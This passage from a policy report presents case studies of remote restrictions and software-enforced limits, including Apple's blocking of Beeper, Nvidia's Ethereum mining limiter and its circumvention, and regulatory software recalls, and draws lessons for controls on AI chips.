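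Beeper and its allies also sought help from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator. Public Knowledge (2024), a consumer-rights group, compared the dispute with the *Carterfone* decision of 1968, in which the FCC made AT&T accept other companies' equipment on its telephone network. It also argued that Apple might have broken accessibility rules, because people with disabilities lose useful functions when a conversation falls back to SMS.

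The Justice Department's antitrust case against Apple had not helped Beeper's users. A judge refused to dismiss the case on 30 June 2025, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Federal Court Allows Attorney General Nessel’s Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple to Proceed* (2025). The two sides were in early settlement talks in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Apple in Early Settlement Talks With DOJ Over Antitrust Case* (2026), but by October they were arguing over documents. Nearly three years after Apple blocked the app, no court had decided whether Apple was allowed to block it.

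Android users still got some of what Beeper had offered when Apple added RCS, a newer standard for text messages, to the iPhone in September 2024. RCS brought read receipts and better pictures to conversations between iPhones and Android phones, though at first without end-to-end encryption.

### AOL and Microsoft, 1999

Microsoft launched MSN Messenger in July 1999, when AOL's Instant Messenger dominated online chat in the United States. Microsoft's program let people sign in with their AOL name and password and talk to friends on AOL's network. AOL blocked it within about a day. Microsoft released a new version, AOL blocked that too, and this continued for months. AOL argued publicly, much as Apple later did, that an outsider was entering its network without permission and that it was dangerous for users to type their AOL passwords into another company's program.

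AOL's last check exploited a security flaw in AOL's own program, so a rival could have passed it only by building in something equally unsafe. Microsoft abandoned the effort that November. AOL had kept its network closed, but the flaw it relied on could have put its own customers at risk. David Auerbach, who worked on Microsoft's side, described these events in the magazine *n+1* in 2014.

Regulators intervened later, with little effect. When the FCC approved AOL's merger with Time Warner in January 2001, it barred the merged company from offering advanced services such as video chat over Time Warner's cable lines until it opened its messenger to competitors. The FCC dropped the condition in 2003. By then AOL's lead had shrunk, but Microsoft's users still couldn't message AOL's.

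AOL was less successful against Trillian, a small independent program that combined several chat networks. AOL repeatedly blocked it in early 2002, but Trillian's developers kept repairing it, and its users were still reaching AOL's network years later. A server's owner can keep an outside program off its network only as long as it thinks the effort is worthwhile.

### Twitter's third-party apps, 2023

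Twitter could shut out Tweetbot and Twitterrific without such a contest because both apps connected openly, using access keys that Twitter had issued to their developers. Both were paid alternatives to Twitter's own app, and Twitterrific, which dated from 2007, was older than Twitter's official iPhone app. On the evening of 12 January 2023, both stopped working without notice. Five days later, Twitter said only that it was enforcing "long-standing" rules. It then changed its developer agreement to ban products that substitute for its own.

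Customers who had paid for a year lost the app partway through. The two companies had to fund most of the refunds themselves, so they asked subscribers to consider declining them. Reddit's new charges drove out most of its independent apps that summer. The developer of Apollo, the best known of them, calculated that the charges would cost him about $20 million a year and shut the app down.

### Why these restrictions held

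A PlayStation 3 owner who refused Sony's update kept Linux, but old copies of Beeper Mini failed along with new ones.

The network's owner can also act faster. Apple could change a rule once for everyone, and Beeper then had to find out what had changed, write a fix, test it and get it onto more than 100,000 phones. That took Beeper nearly three days the first time, and Apple needed only one more change to undo the work. People will also put up with an unofficial games console that crashes now and then, but not with a phone that silently loses messages from their family.

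An outsider's workaround for a server lasts only until the server's owner notices it, and the owner is well placed to notice because every connection arrives at its own computers. By contrast, Sony could not take back the PlayStation 3 key that Hotz published in 2011, and a console running unapproved software may never contact Sony again.

The main constraint on a network's owner is the need to keep serving its own customers. Apple's servers must keep working with millions of older iPhones and Macs, so any new test must be one they can all pass. A strict test risks shutting out legitimate users, as happened to some Mac owners in January 2024.

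### The European duty to open messaging

The European Union has tried to limit this power through the Digital Markets Act of 2022, which regulates "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission designates by name. Article 7 requires a gatekeeper's messaging service to exchange messages, free of charge, with any rival that makes a reasonable request. The duty first covered text, images, voice messages and files sent between two people. It extends to group chats two years after designation and to voice and video calls after four. The gatekeeper must keep the same level of security, including end-to-end encryption, and users can decline to take part.

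The Commission designated Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger in September 2023, so the duty to support calls begins in September 2027. It also investigated iMessage but decided in February 2024 not to designate it, despite its size, because the service was not an important gateway for businesses to reach customers. Beeper would therefore have had no claim against Apple under Article 7, even in Europe.

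WhatsApp's obligation to connect with other messaging services took effect in March 2024. Meta did not announce the first connections until November 2025. They were with two little-known services, BirdyChat and Haiket, and were to reach European users over the following months. People have to switch the feature on, and at launch it worked only on phones. Signal and Threema, two messengers known for their privacy, had said they would not ask to connect because they thought it would weaken the protection they give their users. By 2026, the law had opened WhatsApp's network to a few small services, and most Europeans still needed the app to message friends who used it.

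Under the Act, unlike in Beeper's attempt, a rival has to run its own service, apply to Meta and accept Meta's published technical terms. Meta may take only necessary and proportionate security measures against it. The network's owner still runs the server, but it has to justify a refusal to a regulator, which AOL, Apple and Twitter did not have to do in advance.

### How far this applies to AI chips

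The closest equivalent in AI is rented computing. A cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes because the customer's programs run on the company's machines. A chip in its owner's building can run without connecting to a server, unless its maker designed it to require a renewable permit.

Beeper could not work without Apple's servers, because it needed them to reach the people its users wanted to message. An AI chip does all the useful work itself, so even if it had to get permission from the vendor's server to run, it would need the server for nothing else. Someone who removed the permission check would have a fully working chip, and the vendor might never find out. Such a restriction would therefore be only as strong as the protections inside the chip, which the owner can try to defeat in private for as long as they like.

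## Case report: Nvidia's mining limit on graphics cards

In February 2021 Nvidia set out to halve the speed at which one of its new graphics cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, placing the restrictions in the card and its driver instead of on a server. This is the closest precedent for a rule on AI computing, because Nvidia was restricting one kind of calculation on hardware that customers could use for anything else.

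### Why Nvidia wanted slower cards

In 2021 Ethereum paid people, called miners, to help maintain its transaction records. Their computers competed to guess a code that the rest of the network would accept, and about every 13 seconds one succeeded and earned a reward (Wilson, *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, 2022). Miners call each guess a hash and measure a graphics card's speed in millions of hashes per second (MH/s). They usually pooled their rewards and divided them in proportion to speed, so a card that was twice as fast earned twice as much.

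Gaming cards were good at mining. In February 2021 an RTX 3090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming card, could earn about $15 a day, according to *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021). At that rate it would have earned back its $1,499 list price in about 100 days. Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes straight from distributors, and stores ran out of cards for gamers. Nvidia was selling every card it could make, so the shortage did not hurt its revenue at the time. But after the previous mining boom, miners had sold their used cards to gamers, who then had less reason to buy new ones.

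Nvidia announced two measures on 18 February in Wuebbling's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021). The driver for its forthcoming RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by around 50%. Nvidia would also sell separate mining cards, called CMP, with no display outputs. Gamers have no use for such cards, so miners could not later flood the second-hand market with them.

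Cards already on the market kept their full speed. Nvidia told PC Gamer this, and the magazine reported it in *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*. The limit was therefore applied to cards when they were sold, not afterwards. Nvidia had little choice, because owners of the earlier cards already had drivers without the limit and could keep using them, as Smith and Cutress pointed out. A government that wanted to restrict AI chips already in use would be attempting something Nvidia did not try.

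### Recognising one calculation

To slow down mining without slowing down games, Nvidia's software had to identify mining from the instructions a program sent to the graphics card. These are instructions to read memory and do arithmetic, and they don't include the program's purpose. A mining program's instructions can look much like those of a physics simulation.

Ethereum mining was easier to detect than it might have been because every miner had to perform the same published calculation, which repeatedly read scattered pieces of a data set of more than 4 GB. Miners could not switch to a different calculation to avoid detection, because the rest of the network would have rejected their answers. Nvidia wrote that its driver looked for "specific attributes" of the Ethereum calculation, but it did not name them.

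Commenters on Smith and Cutress's article disagreed about how well this would work. Billy Tallis wrote that knowing when to apply the lock was harder for Nvidia than making it secure, and compared the project to putting an antivirus program in a graphics driver. Another commenter replied that viruses change all the time, whereas changing a cryptocurrency's calculation splits the currency in two and causes major disruption.

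Tests suggest that the limit rarely slowed programs other than mining software. In October 2021 Puget Systems, a workstation maker, compared two RTX 3070 cards that differed only in the limit. The limited card was no slower at video editing, 3D rendering or building 3D models from photographs. The company tested only one card of each type and did not test machine-learning software.

The limit also applied only to Ethereum mining. Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* reported that a limited RTX 3060 could still earn up to $7 a day from other cryptocurrencies. At that rate, a miner could have recovered the card's $329 list price in about seven weeks. According to the same article, even a slight change to Ethereum's rules would probably make the limit useless.

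Nvidia was confident that owners could not remove the limit. Its head of communications, Bryan Del Rizzo, described "a secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS", meaning the card's firmware. The company said that going back to an older driver would not restore mining speed, which was true at the time because every driver that supported the desktop RTX 3060 contained the limit.

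### Nvidia's own driver lifts the limit

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. That day, Sandhu (2021), in *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Gaming OC 12GB*, measured its mining speed at 22 MH/s, against 51 MH/s for the RTX 3060 Ti, a somewhat faster card without the limit. HotHardware's *No, NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 3060 Crypto Mining Hash Rate Limiter* cited a tester who had found a reduction of only about 38%. In later tests, the first RTX 3060 cards began mining at about 40 MH/s and slowed down only after a while. This may explain the difference, since the result would depend on how long a test ran.

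In early March there were mistaken reports that someone had already defeated the limit. The screenshots showed a different cryptocurrency, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*. Accurate reports followed about a week later. Nvidia had published a test driver for developers, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiting code, and many RTX 3060 cards mined at full speed with it.

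Nvidia admitted the mistake on 16 March, 19 days after the launch. It said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it. By then other websites had copies, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* found easy to locate. The cards accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. The driver had no expiry date, so people could keep using it indefinitely, as Smith noted in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (2021).

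The limit still worked in some set-ups. The driver also ran only on Windows, while large mining operations mostly used Linux. Smith estimated that a card mining at full speed made a profit of about $5 a day.

### Revised cards

Nvidia could not fix the mining limit on RTX 3060 cards it had already sold, so it changed the ones it was still making. From mid-May 2021, new RTX 3060 cards needed driver 466.27 or later. Smith, in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021), guessed that Nvidia had used rollback protection to block older firmware, and that the new firmware refused older drivers. The new driver had a lower number than the faulty one because Nvidia develops several series of drivers in parallel. A rule that rejected only drivers numbered below 466.27 would therefore have let the faulty driver through.

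Nvidia did not label the revised RTX 3060 cards, so buyers could not tell them from the earlier ones. That month it also began to limit new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Because it had first sold those models at full speed, it had its partners print "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, on the boxes of the new versions. Wuebbling repeated in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the change did not apply to cards customers already owned.

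At first the revised cards performed as Nvidia intended. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3080 Ti, 3060 LHR Tested in Cryptomining Workloads* (2021) reported that the new RTX 3060 mined at about 21 MH/s from the start and ran games as fast as before. Tom's Hardware's *Tests Preview Limits of Nvidia's Crypto-Limited RTX 3060 LHR, RTX 3080 Ti* described an early test in which the more powerful RTX 3080 Ti mined at 58 MH/s, about half the speed of an unlimited RTX 3090.

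Mining software had recovered about 70% of full speed by August 2021, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash restored full speed on most models, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. An outside test confirmed the result on an RTX 3080 Ti. Later that month, NiceHash restored 90% of full speed on two models released in 2022 with a third version of the limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

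In October 2022 Nvidia released an official driver without the limit. The evidence comes from two users, one on Reddit and one on YouTube, who reached full speed with ordinary mining software, according to Digital Trends' *Nvidia just changed its mind on a controversial cryptomining feature*. Ethereum had stopped using miners the month before.

| Date | Card | Ethereum mining speed | Reported by |
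|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | RTX 3060 at launch | 22 MH/s | Sandhu |
| May 2021 | Revised RTX 3060 | About 21 MH/s | TechPowerUp |
| October 2022 | RTX 3060 with the official driver | 47 MH/s | Digital Trends |
| About May 2021 | RTX 3080 Ti before its release | 58 MH/s | Tom's Hardware |
| Before May 2022 | RTX 3080 Ti after partial recovery | 85 to 88 MH/s | PC Gamer |
| May 2022 | RTX 3080 Ti after full recovery | 117 MH/s | PC Gamer |
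| October 2022 | RTX 3080 Ti with the official driver | 112 MH/s | Digital Trends |

The limit on the revised cards still reduced miners' output. It held in full for up to three months, and for roughly nine months after that miners could reach only about 70% of normal speed. It had little effect in the last four months before Ethereum mining ended. A miner who bought a revised card in late May 2021 and always used the best software available would have lost about a quarter of the card's possible output over the whole period. That is much less than the half that Nvidia announced, but a delay of a year would still be useful for some purposes.

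### The theft of February 2022

On 23 February 2022 intruders broke into Nvidia's network and took employee passwords and confidential files. Lapsus$, a loosely organised extortion group, claimed responsibility and said it had about a terabyte of data. It threatened to publish the data unless Nvidia removed the mining limit, and it offered a way around the limit for sale, according to TechPowerUp's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* (2022). It then released more than 400,000 files, mostly source code. SecurityWeek reported that the email addresses and passwords of more than 71,000 employees were probably circulating, and that the group had apparently also asked for $1 million.

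Nvidia confirmed the theft and kept the limit. NiceHash restored full mining speed about ten weeks later, but the timing alone does not show that the stolen files helped.

The leak also contained two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which Windows uses to check who made a piece of software. Both had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them. Criminals were using them to sign malware within a day, according to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022). Microsoft could block the certificates, but that risked blocking genuine Nvidia drivers too. MalwareBazaar, a public database of malicious files, logged its most recent example of malware signed this way in March 2026, four years after the leak.

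These certificates are different from the keys that protect a graphics card's firmware. With those keys, the thieves could have signed firmware without the limit. A British jury held two teenagers responsible for the Nvidia hack. In December 2023 a judge sent Arion Kurtaj, 18, to a secure hospital for an unlimited period and gave a 17-year-old a youth rehabilitation order, according to City of London Police. A company that signs restrictions for AI chips would have to protect its keys against much more capable thieves.

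### Prices and supply

In the quarter to 1 August 2021, over 80% of the current-generation GeForce cards Nvidia shipped had the limit, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*. Miners could buy limited cards too, and their software had by then recovered 70% of the mining speed, so the figure doesn't show who bought the cards. TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* nonetheless took it as a sign that most had gone to gamers. Nvidia told investors that cryptocurrency's contribution to its gaming revenue was "difficult to quantify".

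The separate mining cards brought in $266 million that quarter, short of Nvidia's $400 million forecast. Nvidia blamed reduced mining profits and expected little revenue from the cards afterwards. Smith and Cutress had noted in February that the best mining card was also slower than an RTX 3080 and used more power, managing 86 MH/s on 320 watts against the RTX 3080's 98 MH/s on 224 watts.

Resale prices stayed very high after the revised cards appeared. Wilson collected the average daily prices of four Nvidia models on the resale site StockX from June to September 2021. They sold for between 1.5 and 2.6 times their list prices. Wilson also offers a simple model of what a miner would pay for a card:

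C = a × H × E × T

Here C is the price of the card, H its mining speed, E the price of Ethereum and T how long the miner expects to keep mining. The factor *a* is the amount of Ethereum the network pays per unit of mining speed per unit of time. The model leaves out the cost of electricity.

Halving a card's mining speed halves the price a miner would pay. The RTX 3080 sold for $1,661 on average in Wilson's data, so even if the limit had worked perfectly, miners would have paid about $830, more than the list price of $699. Once they could reach 70% of full speed, they would have paid about $1,160. On these figures, the limit could have lowered resale prices but not ended the shortage.

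Wilson did not test the limit. The sample consisted of Founders Edition cards, which Nvidia sells under its own name, and Puget Systems knew of no limited Founders Edition of the RTX 3070. A better test would compare the resale prices of limited and unlimited versions of the same model. Wilson did find that a 1% rise in Ethereum's price was associated with a rise of about 0.22% in the price of the RTX 3080 and 0.19% in that of the RTX 3060 Ti, the two cards that gave miners the most speed for the money. The other two models showed no significant link. Even for the RTX 3080, changes in Ethereum's price explained less than a tenth of the daily variation in the card's price.

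In 2022 the other terms in the formula fell by much more than the limit had ever reduced H. Ethereum's price dropped from about $4,800 in November 2021 to around $1,000 the following June. On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to "proof of stake", a system that selects record-keepers by how much currency they have pledged instead of by computing speed. Miners had long known about the switch, so T had been shrinking as well. Slashdot's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* quotes a report that some cards already sold at or below list price by the time NiceHash fully overcame the limit in May. If the limit had been the main thing holding prices down, they should have risen as it failed. *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022), an analysis on a personal blog, found that sold prices on eBay fell sharply as the switch approached.

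The end of the mining boom therefore almost certainly helped gamers more than the limit did. The limit may have helped some of them find a card in 2021, but nobody has published a measurement of how many.

### From mining to AI computing

The developer driver removed the limit without anyone breaking a signature or stealing a key. A software restriction has to be included in every version the vendor signs, and a vendor of AI chips signs many versions for different systems and customers. Owners who benefit from a mistake have no reason to install the corrected version, and data-centre operators often stay on a fixed driver version anyway. An expiry date in each driver would limit the damage, but it would have the drawbacks of any expiring permit.

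Recognising AI work would be harder than recognising Ethereum mining. Ethereum miners all had to run the same algorithm for the network to accept their results, whereas developers write their own AI programs and change them constantly. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which chips also perform for small models and many scientific programs. Regulators are often concerned with the total size of a training run, but a large run is spread over thousands of chips, each of which handles only a fraction of it. A restriction that misidentified an engineering simulation as a training run would slow down a customer who had done nothing wrong. Switching a chip off when its permit expires is simpler, because it doesn't require detecting what the owner is using the chip for.

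Miners also had an unusually direct reason to defeat the limit. By Wilson's figures from September 2021, an RTX 3080 at full speed brought in $11.75 a day, so a limit that halved its speed would cost the owner almost $6 a day, or more than $2 million a year for an operation with 1,000 such cards. By comparison, the bounty for restoring offline use to Echelon's exercise machines was a single payment of $20,000. AI chips can also earn money every hour, so an owner under a similar restriction would have a similar incentive.

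The comparison with miners has limits, though. Mining was legal, and a miner who got around the limit risked little, whereas a cloud company that evaded an export rule would risk prosecution and the loss of its supplier. A smuggler has already accepted the legal risk and may behave more like a miner. Nvidia also had mixed incentives, since it made money from every card a miner bought. Some readers suspected it had released the developer driver on purpose, though they had no evidence. A regulator could penalise a chip company for such a mistake, giving it a stronger reason to check each release.

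## Case reports: regulators that relied on software updates

Safety and emissions regulators have also relied on software updates to change products that people already owned, usually as part of a recall. The company writes and delivers the software, but it does so to comply with a public rule, and an owner who refuses the update may face legal consequences. These recalls are closer to what a government would do with AI chips than HP's printer updates or Nvidia's mining limit are. For some recalls, the regulator publishes how many products have received the fix, a figure missing from the commercial cases.

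### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung started selling the Galaxy Note 7 in August 2016, and within weeks some of the batteries caught fire. Samsung recalled the phone with the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can order recalls of dangerous products but usually negotiates them. By October the recall covered all of the roughly 1.9 million phones sold in the United States. Owners could exchange the phone or get a refund, and the government banned it from aircraft.

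By early November, when Samsung announced an update that limited charging to 60% of the battery's capacity, owners had returned or exchanged nearly 85% of the phones (Weiss 2016). On 9 December Samsung put the share at more than 93%, which left about 133,000 phones unreturned (Kastrenakes 2016). To persuade the remaining owners to return theirs, it announced a second update that would stop the phones from charging at all. Distribution would start on 19 December and take up to 30 days.

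Mobile carriers had to send out the update, and Verizon, the largest, refused, according to Fortune (2016). Neowin's *Verizon won't release update to break Galaxy Note7 devices in the US* quotes Verizon's own safety concern, that customers travelling over the holidays could not reach "family, first responders or medical professionals" in an emergency. MobileSyrup (2016) found this ironic, since the phone was already banned from flights. The other big carriers agreed to send the update but chose their own dates, from 27 December to 8 January, according to MacRumors (2016).

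Verizon changed its mind on 15 December without explaining why, Fortune reported, and sent the update on 5 January. The recall bound Samsung, so a carrier that Samsung depended on could delay a safety measure by 17 days, apparently without penalty. AI chip vendors often depend on other companies in the same way, because server makers and cloud companies test and distribute firmware for the machines that contain the chips.

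The update can only have influenced the last 7% of owners, because the other 93% had already returned their phones in response to the refund, the flight ban and the fear of fire. In January 2017 Samsung put the return rate at 96%. The update's effect is unknown, because some of the last owners would have returned the phone anyway and Samsung did not publish how many phones installed it.

In Canada, Samsung used an update to cut the phone off from mobile networks, according to Neowin. New Zealand's carriers blocked the phone on their own networks in November 2016, so owners could not avoid the block by declining an update.

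### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that many of its diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. EU Regulation 715/2007 prohibits such "defeat devices", with a few exceptions. That October Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) ordered Volkswagen to recall about 2.4 million cars in Germany. Around 10 million cars outside the United States and Canada had the same type of engine, according to Volkswagen's *EA 189 vehicles in the EU/rest of the world*.

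Volkswagen had to design a fix for each group of cars, and the KBA had to approve it before the recall of that group could begin. This took more than a year. The KBA cleared 460,000 cars with 1.2-litre engines in August 2016 (Korosec, 2016, *German Regulators Approve Volkswagen Diesel Emissions Fix*) and the last 14,000 cars in early 2017. Most cars needed only new software, but a workshop had to install it. According to Just Auto, Volkswagen therefore wrote to German owners twice, first to tell them their car was covered by the recall and then to ask them to make an appointment.

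Some owners refused the update. The KBA had found that it did not harm fuel consumption, power or torque, but The Truth About Cars' *Germany Tells Owners of Cheating Volkswagen Diesels to Get Their Cars Neutered* (2018) cited German reports of engines losing up to 10% of their performance. Owners suing Volkswagen also worried about changing the software that was their main evidence. In 2018 the KBA told the remaining owners to have the update installed or lose their registration. Officials in Hamburg and Munich had already taken several cars off the road.

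By then more than 90% of the German cars had the fix. Across the EU, the European Commission put the share at about 80% in mid-2018. Several other countries let owners decide, so the gap suggests that requiring the fix raised uptake, although Volkswagen also has more workshops in Germany than elsewhere, which may have contributed.

The update itself reduced exhaust cleaning when the outside temperature fell below 15°C or rose above 33°C. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a function like this is a defeat device, and that protecting the engine could not justify it if it operated for most of the year. In February 2023 an administrative court in Schleswig held that the KBA should not have approved the software for some Volkswagen Golf models. German authorities had threatened to cancel the registration of cars whose owners did not install the update, which under this ruling broke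 the same regulation as the original software.

### Tesla's recalls

In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car-safety regulator, and fix it free of charge. The fix can be a software update. NHTSA can investigate suspected defects and order recalls, so companies usually agree to a recall before NHTSA orders it.

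In October 2020 Tesla gave some drivers testing its Full Self-Driving software a "rolling stop" function. If they switched it on, the car could roll through an all-way stop junction at up to 5.6 mph, provided it detected no moving cars or pedestrians nearby and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. American traffic law requires a full stop. NHTSA met Tesla about the function on 10 and 19 January 2022, and on 20 January Tesla decided to disable it with a firmware update, which it planned to start sending in early February, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022).

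The recall covered 53,822 cars, which Tesla identified from its records of the firmware on each car. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the function, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues" (Claims Journal, *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs*, 2022). Tesla promised to keep the function disabled in all later firmware, the kind of commitment that Nvidia broke with its developer driver. The recall database page *Vehicle may fail to stop at stop sign* lists the recall as 100% complete. Tesla planned to post letters to owners on 28 March, so many cars had probably lost the function before the formal notice arrived.

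Carmakers have to submit progress reports on larger recalls, and NHTSA publishes them. Tesla carried out three of these recalls through software updates. They concerned sounds that could drown out a car's pedestrian warning (*Recall Quarterly Report 22V-235*, 2023), a seat-belt chime (*Recall Quarterly Report 22V-045*, 2024) and driver assistance (*Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026). A fourth recall, for wrongly reassembled seat-belt buckles, needed a physical repair (*Recall Annual Report 22V798*, 2025).

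| Recall | Remedy | Cars | Share fixed in an earlier report | Share fixed in the latest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds played outside the car | Update that disables them while driving | 594,894 | 90.4% (July 2022) | 99.5% (October 2023) |
| Seat-belt chime | Update that corrects the warning | 817,143 | 95.3% (April 2023) | 97.4% (May 2024) |
| Driver assistance | Update that adds warnings and limits | 2,031,220 | 89.7% (May 2024) | 98.8% (January 2026) |
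| Seat-belt buckles | Physical repair | 24,064 | 75.9% (July 2024) | 85.6% (October 2025) |

The updates reached about nine cars in ten within months, while the buckle repair had reached a smaller share after almost three years. Progress then slowed. In October 2025, 25,586 cars still lacked the driver-assistance update, and Tesla fixed only 1,858 of them in the next three months. The reports are also crude. Tesla entered zero for scrapped, exported or stolen cars in a group of two million, some of them more than ten years old. Some of the 1.2% still without the update have probably left American roads.

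These figures measure installation. In the driver-assistance recall, NHTSA soon doubted whether the installed update did enough.

### Doubts about whether the updates worked

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed under the driver's supervision, in August 2021. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system had apparently played a part. Tesla agreed to a recall in December 2023 "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", according to AutoInformed's chronology. The investigation had taken 28 months, far longer than it took to deliver the software update to most cars.

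The update enlarged some warnings, checked drivers' attention more strictly in certain situations and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored the alerts. The suspension temporarily revokes a capability after sale, depending on what the individual owner does. Tesla had used the same kind of remote control to remove features from resold cars, but here it was carrying out a recall.

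On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a new one into the remedy itself (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. That number alone does not prove the update failed, because about 1.8 million cars had it and some would have crashed anyway. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla how many miles the cars had driven each week, with and without Autopilot and with and without the update, to compare crash rates.

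NHTSA also had doubts that did not depend on crash counts. Its test centre covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. One part of the remedy, a simpler way to switch Autopilot on, was off by default in cars already on the road. Owners had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving. Fortune (2024) reported that Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated driving, asked how Tesla could have a remedy that "doesn't actually get turned on".

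Tesla also changed the settings of another part of the remedy after the recall, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). NHTSA did not say whether the change weakened that part, and asked Tesla why it made the change. A vendor that adds a restriction through a software update can later loosen it the same way, and a regulator may not notice unless it tests the product repeatedly.

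NHTSA also used its power to demand information, asking Tesla when it had sent the update to each car and when the car had installed it. A regulator of AI chips would also have to get this data from the vendor, unless it had access to signed reports from the chips themselves.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is a cleaner test because it owns its cars and no customer can refuse an update. In late 2025 NHTSA looked into reports that Waymo cars were driving past stopped school buses. Waymo updated its whole fleet of more than 3,000 cars by mid-November and filed a recall in December. It reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that every affected car had the new software. Most of the known violations happened after that. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 of the cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus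 Safety Violations* (2026).

The update had been installed on all the cars, yet they apparently kept breaking the rule. To make a car wait for a school bus, software has to recognise the situation, as Nvidia's limit had to recognise mining, and it can get that wrong. Removing the rolling stop was easier because Tesla only had to disable a function it had written. In other cases NHTSA has judged updates sufficient. In 2026 it closed inquiries into Tesla's power steering and into a feature that moves a parked Tesla by remote control, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

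### Router radios

The FCC regulates US telecoms and decides which radio equipment can be sold in the country. In 2014, after some devices interfered with weather radar at airports, it required makers of 5 GHz Wi-Fi devices to prevent third-party software from operating the radio outside its approved frequencies and power. The rule applied to new designs from June 2015 and to all such devices on sale from June 2016, so routers already in people's homes were exempt.

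Many owners replace their router's firmware with third-party firmware such as OpenWrt or DD-WRT, often to get security fixes after the maker stops supplying them. In guidance published in March 2015, the FCC asked manufacturers how they prevented the installation of such firmware, and named DD-WRT as an example. Developers feared that manufacturers would lock the whole router, because that was cheaper than protecting only the radio. That October about 260 network experts, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, proposed instead that manufacturers publish their code and commit to security updates. In November the FCC removed the reference to DD-WRT and said it did not intend to ban such firmware.

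The fear was partly justified. In early 2016 the Chinese manufacturer TP-Link began blocking third-party firmware on routers sold in the United States and blamed the FCC's rules. Linksys, a competitor, protected the radio settings separately and kept some of its models open to third-party firmware.

The FCC then settled with TP-Link in August 2016 over a different fault. TP-Link had sold routers with a setting that let users exceed the power limits on some channels in the 2.4 GHz band. It paid $200,000. Although the FCC had earlier alarmed developers of third-party firmware, TP-Link also agreed in the settlement to look for ways to allow such firmware on its 5 GHz routers without breaking the radio rules.

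There is no public count of the routers that TP-Link locked, and third-party firmware still supports many of its models. The rule's effect on owners depended on how each manufacturer complied. A government that ordered chip companies to restrict one capability could face the same problem, since a company might find it simplest to block all firmware and drivers it had not signed, including those that researchers and cloud companies write for unrelated purposes.

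### Drone flight limits

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the consumer drones sold in the United States, began building flight restrictions into its products in 2013. The drone used its location and a map to block takeoff near major airports and other sensitive sites, or to prompt the pilot to get authorisation first. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sets US flight rules, did not require these restrictions. By 2017, some owners were using modified software without them.

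On 13 January 2025 DJI announced that its apps would no longer block flights in the United States and would instead show the FAA's map and a warning the pilot could dismiss. DJI had made a similar change in several European countries a year earlier. It argued that pilots were responsible for obeying the law, and that the FAA could now identify offenders because drones had to broadcast their identity and position.

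DJI announced the change four days after one of its drones hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles, though it described the timing as a coincidence. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, warned that the change could greatly affect safety, especially among pilots who knew little about airspace rules. No public figures show how many drones received the change or whether illegal flights increased.

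The FAA had no legal grounds to object, since no rule required the block. The agency had benefited for over a decade from a restriction it didn't control, and DJI removed the restriction when it no longer saw a reason to keep it. A chip company that voluntarily limits its products could do the same.

### The tractors from Melitopol

The machines in the Ukrainian case had much in common with smuggled chips, although no regulator took part. On 1 May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had emptied a farm-machinery dealership in the occupied city of Melitopol, taking 27 John Deere machines worth nearly $5 million. They moved some of the machines to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away. Satellite positioning showed where the machines were, and when the new holders tried to use them, they found that they had been locked remotely.

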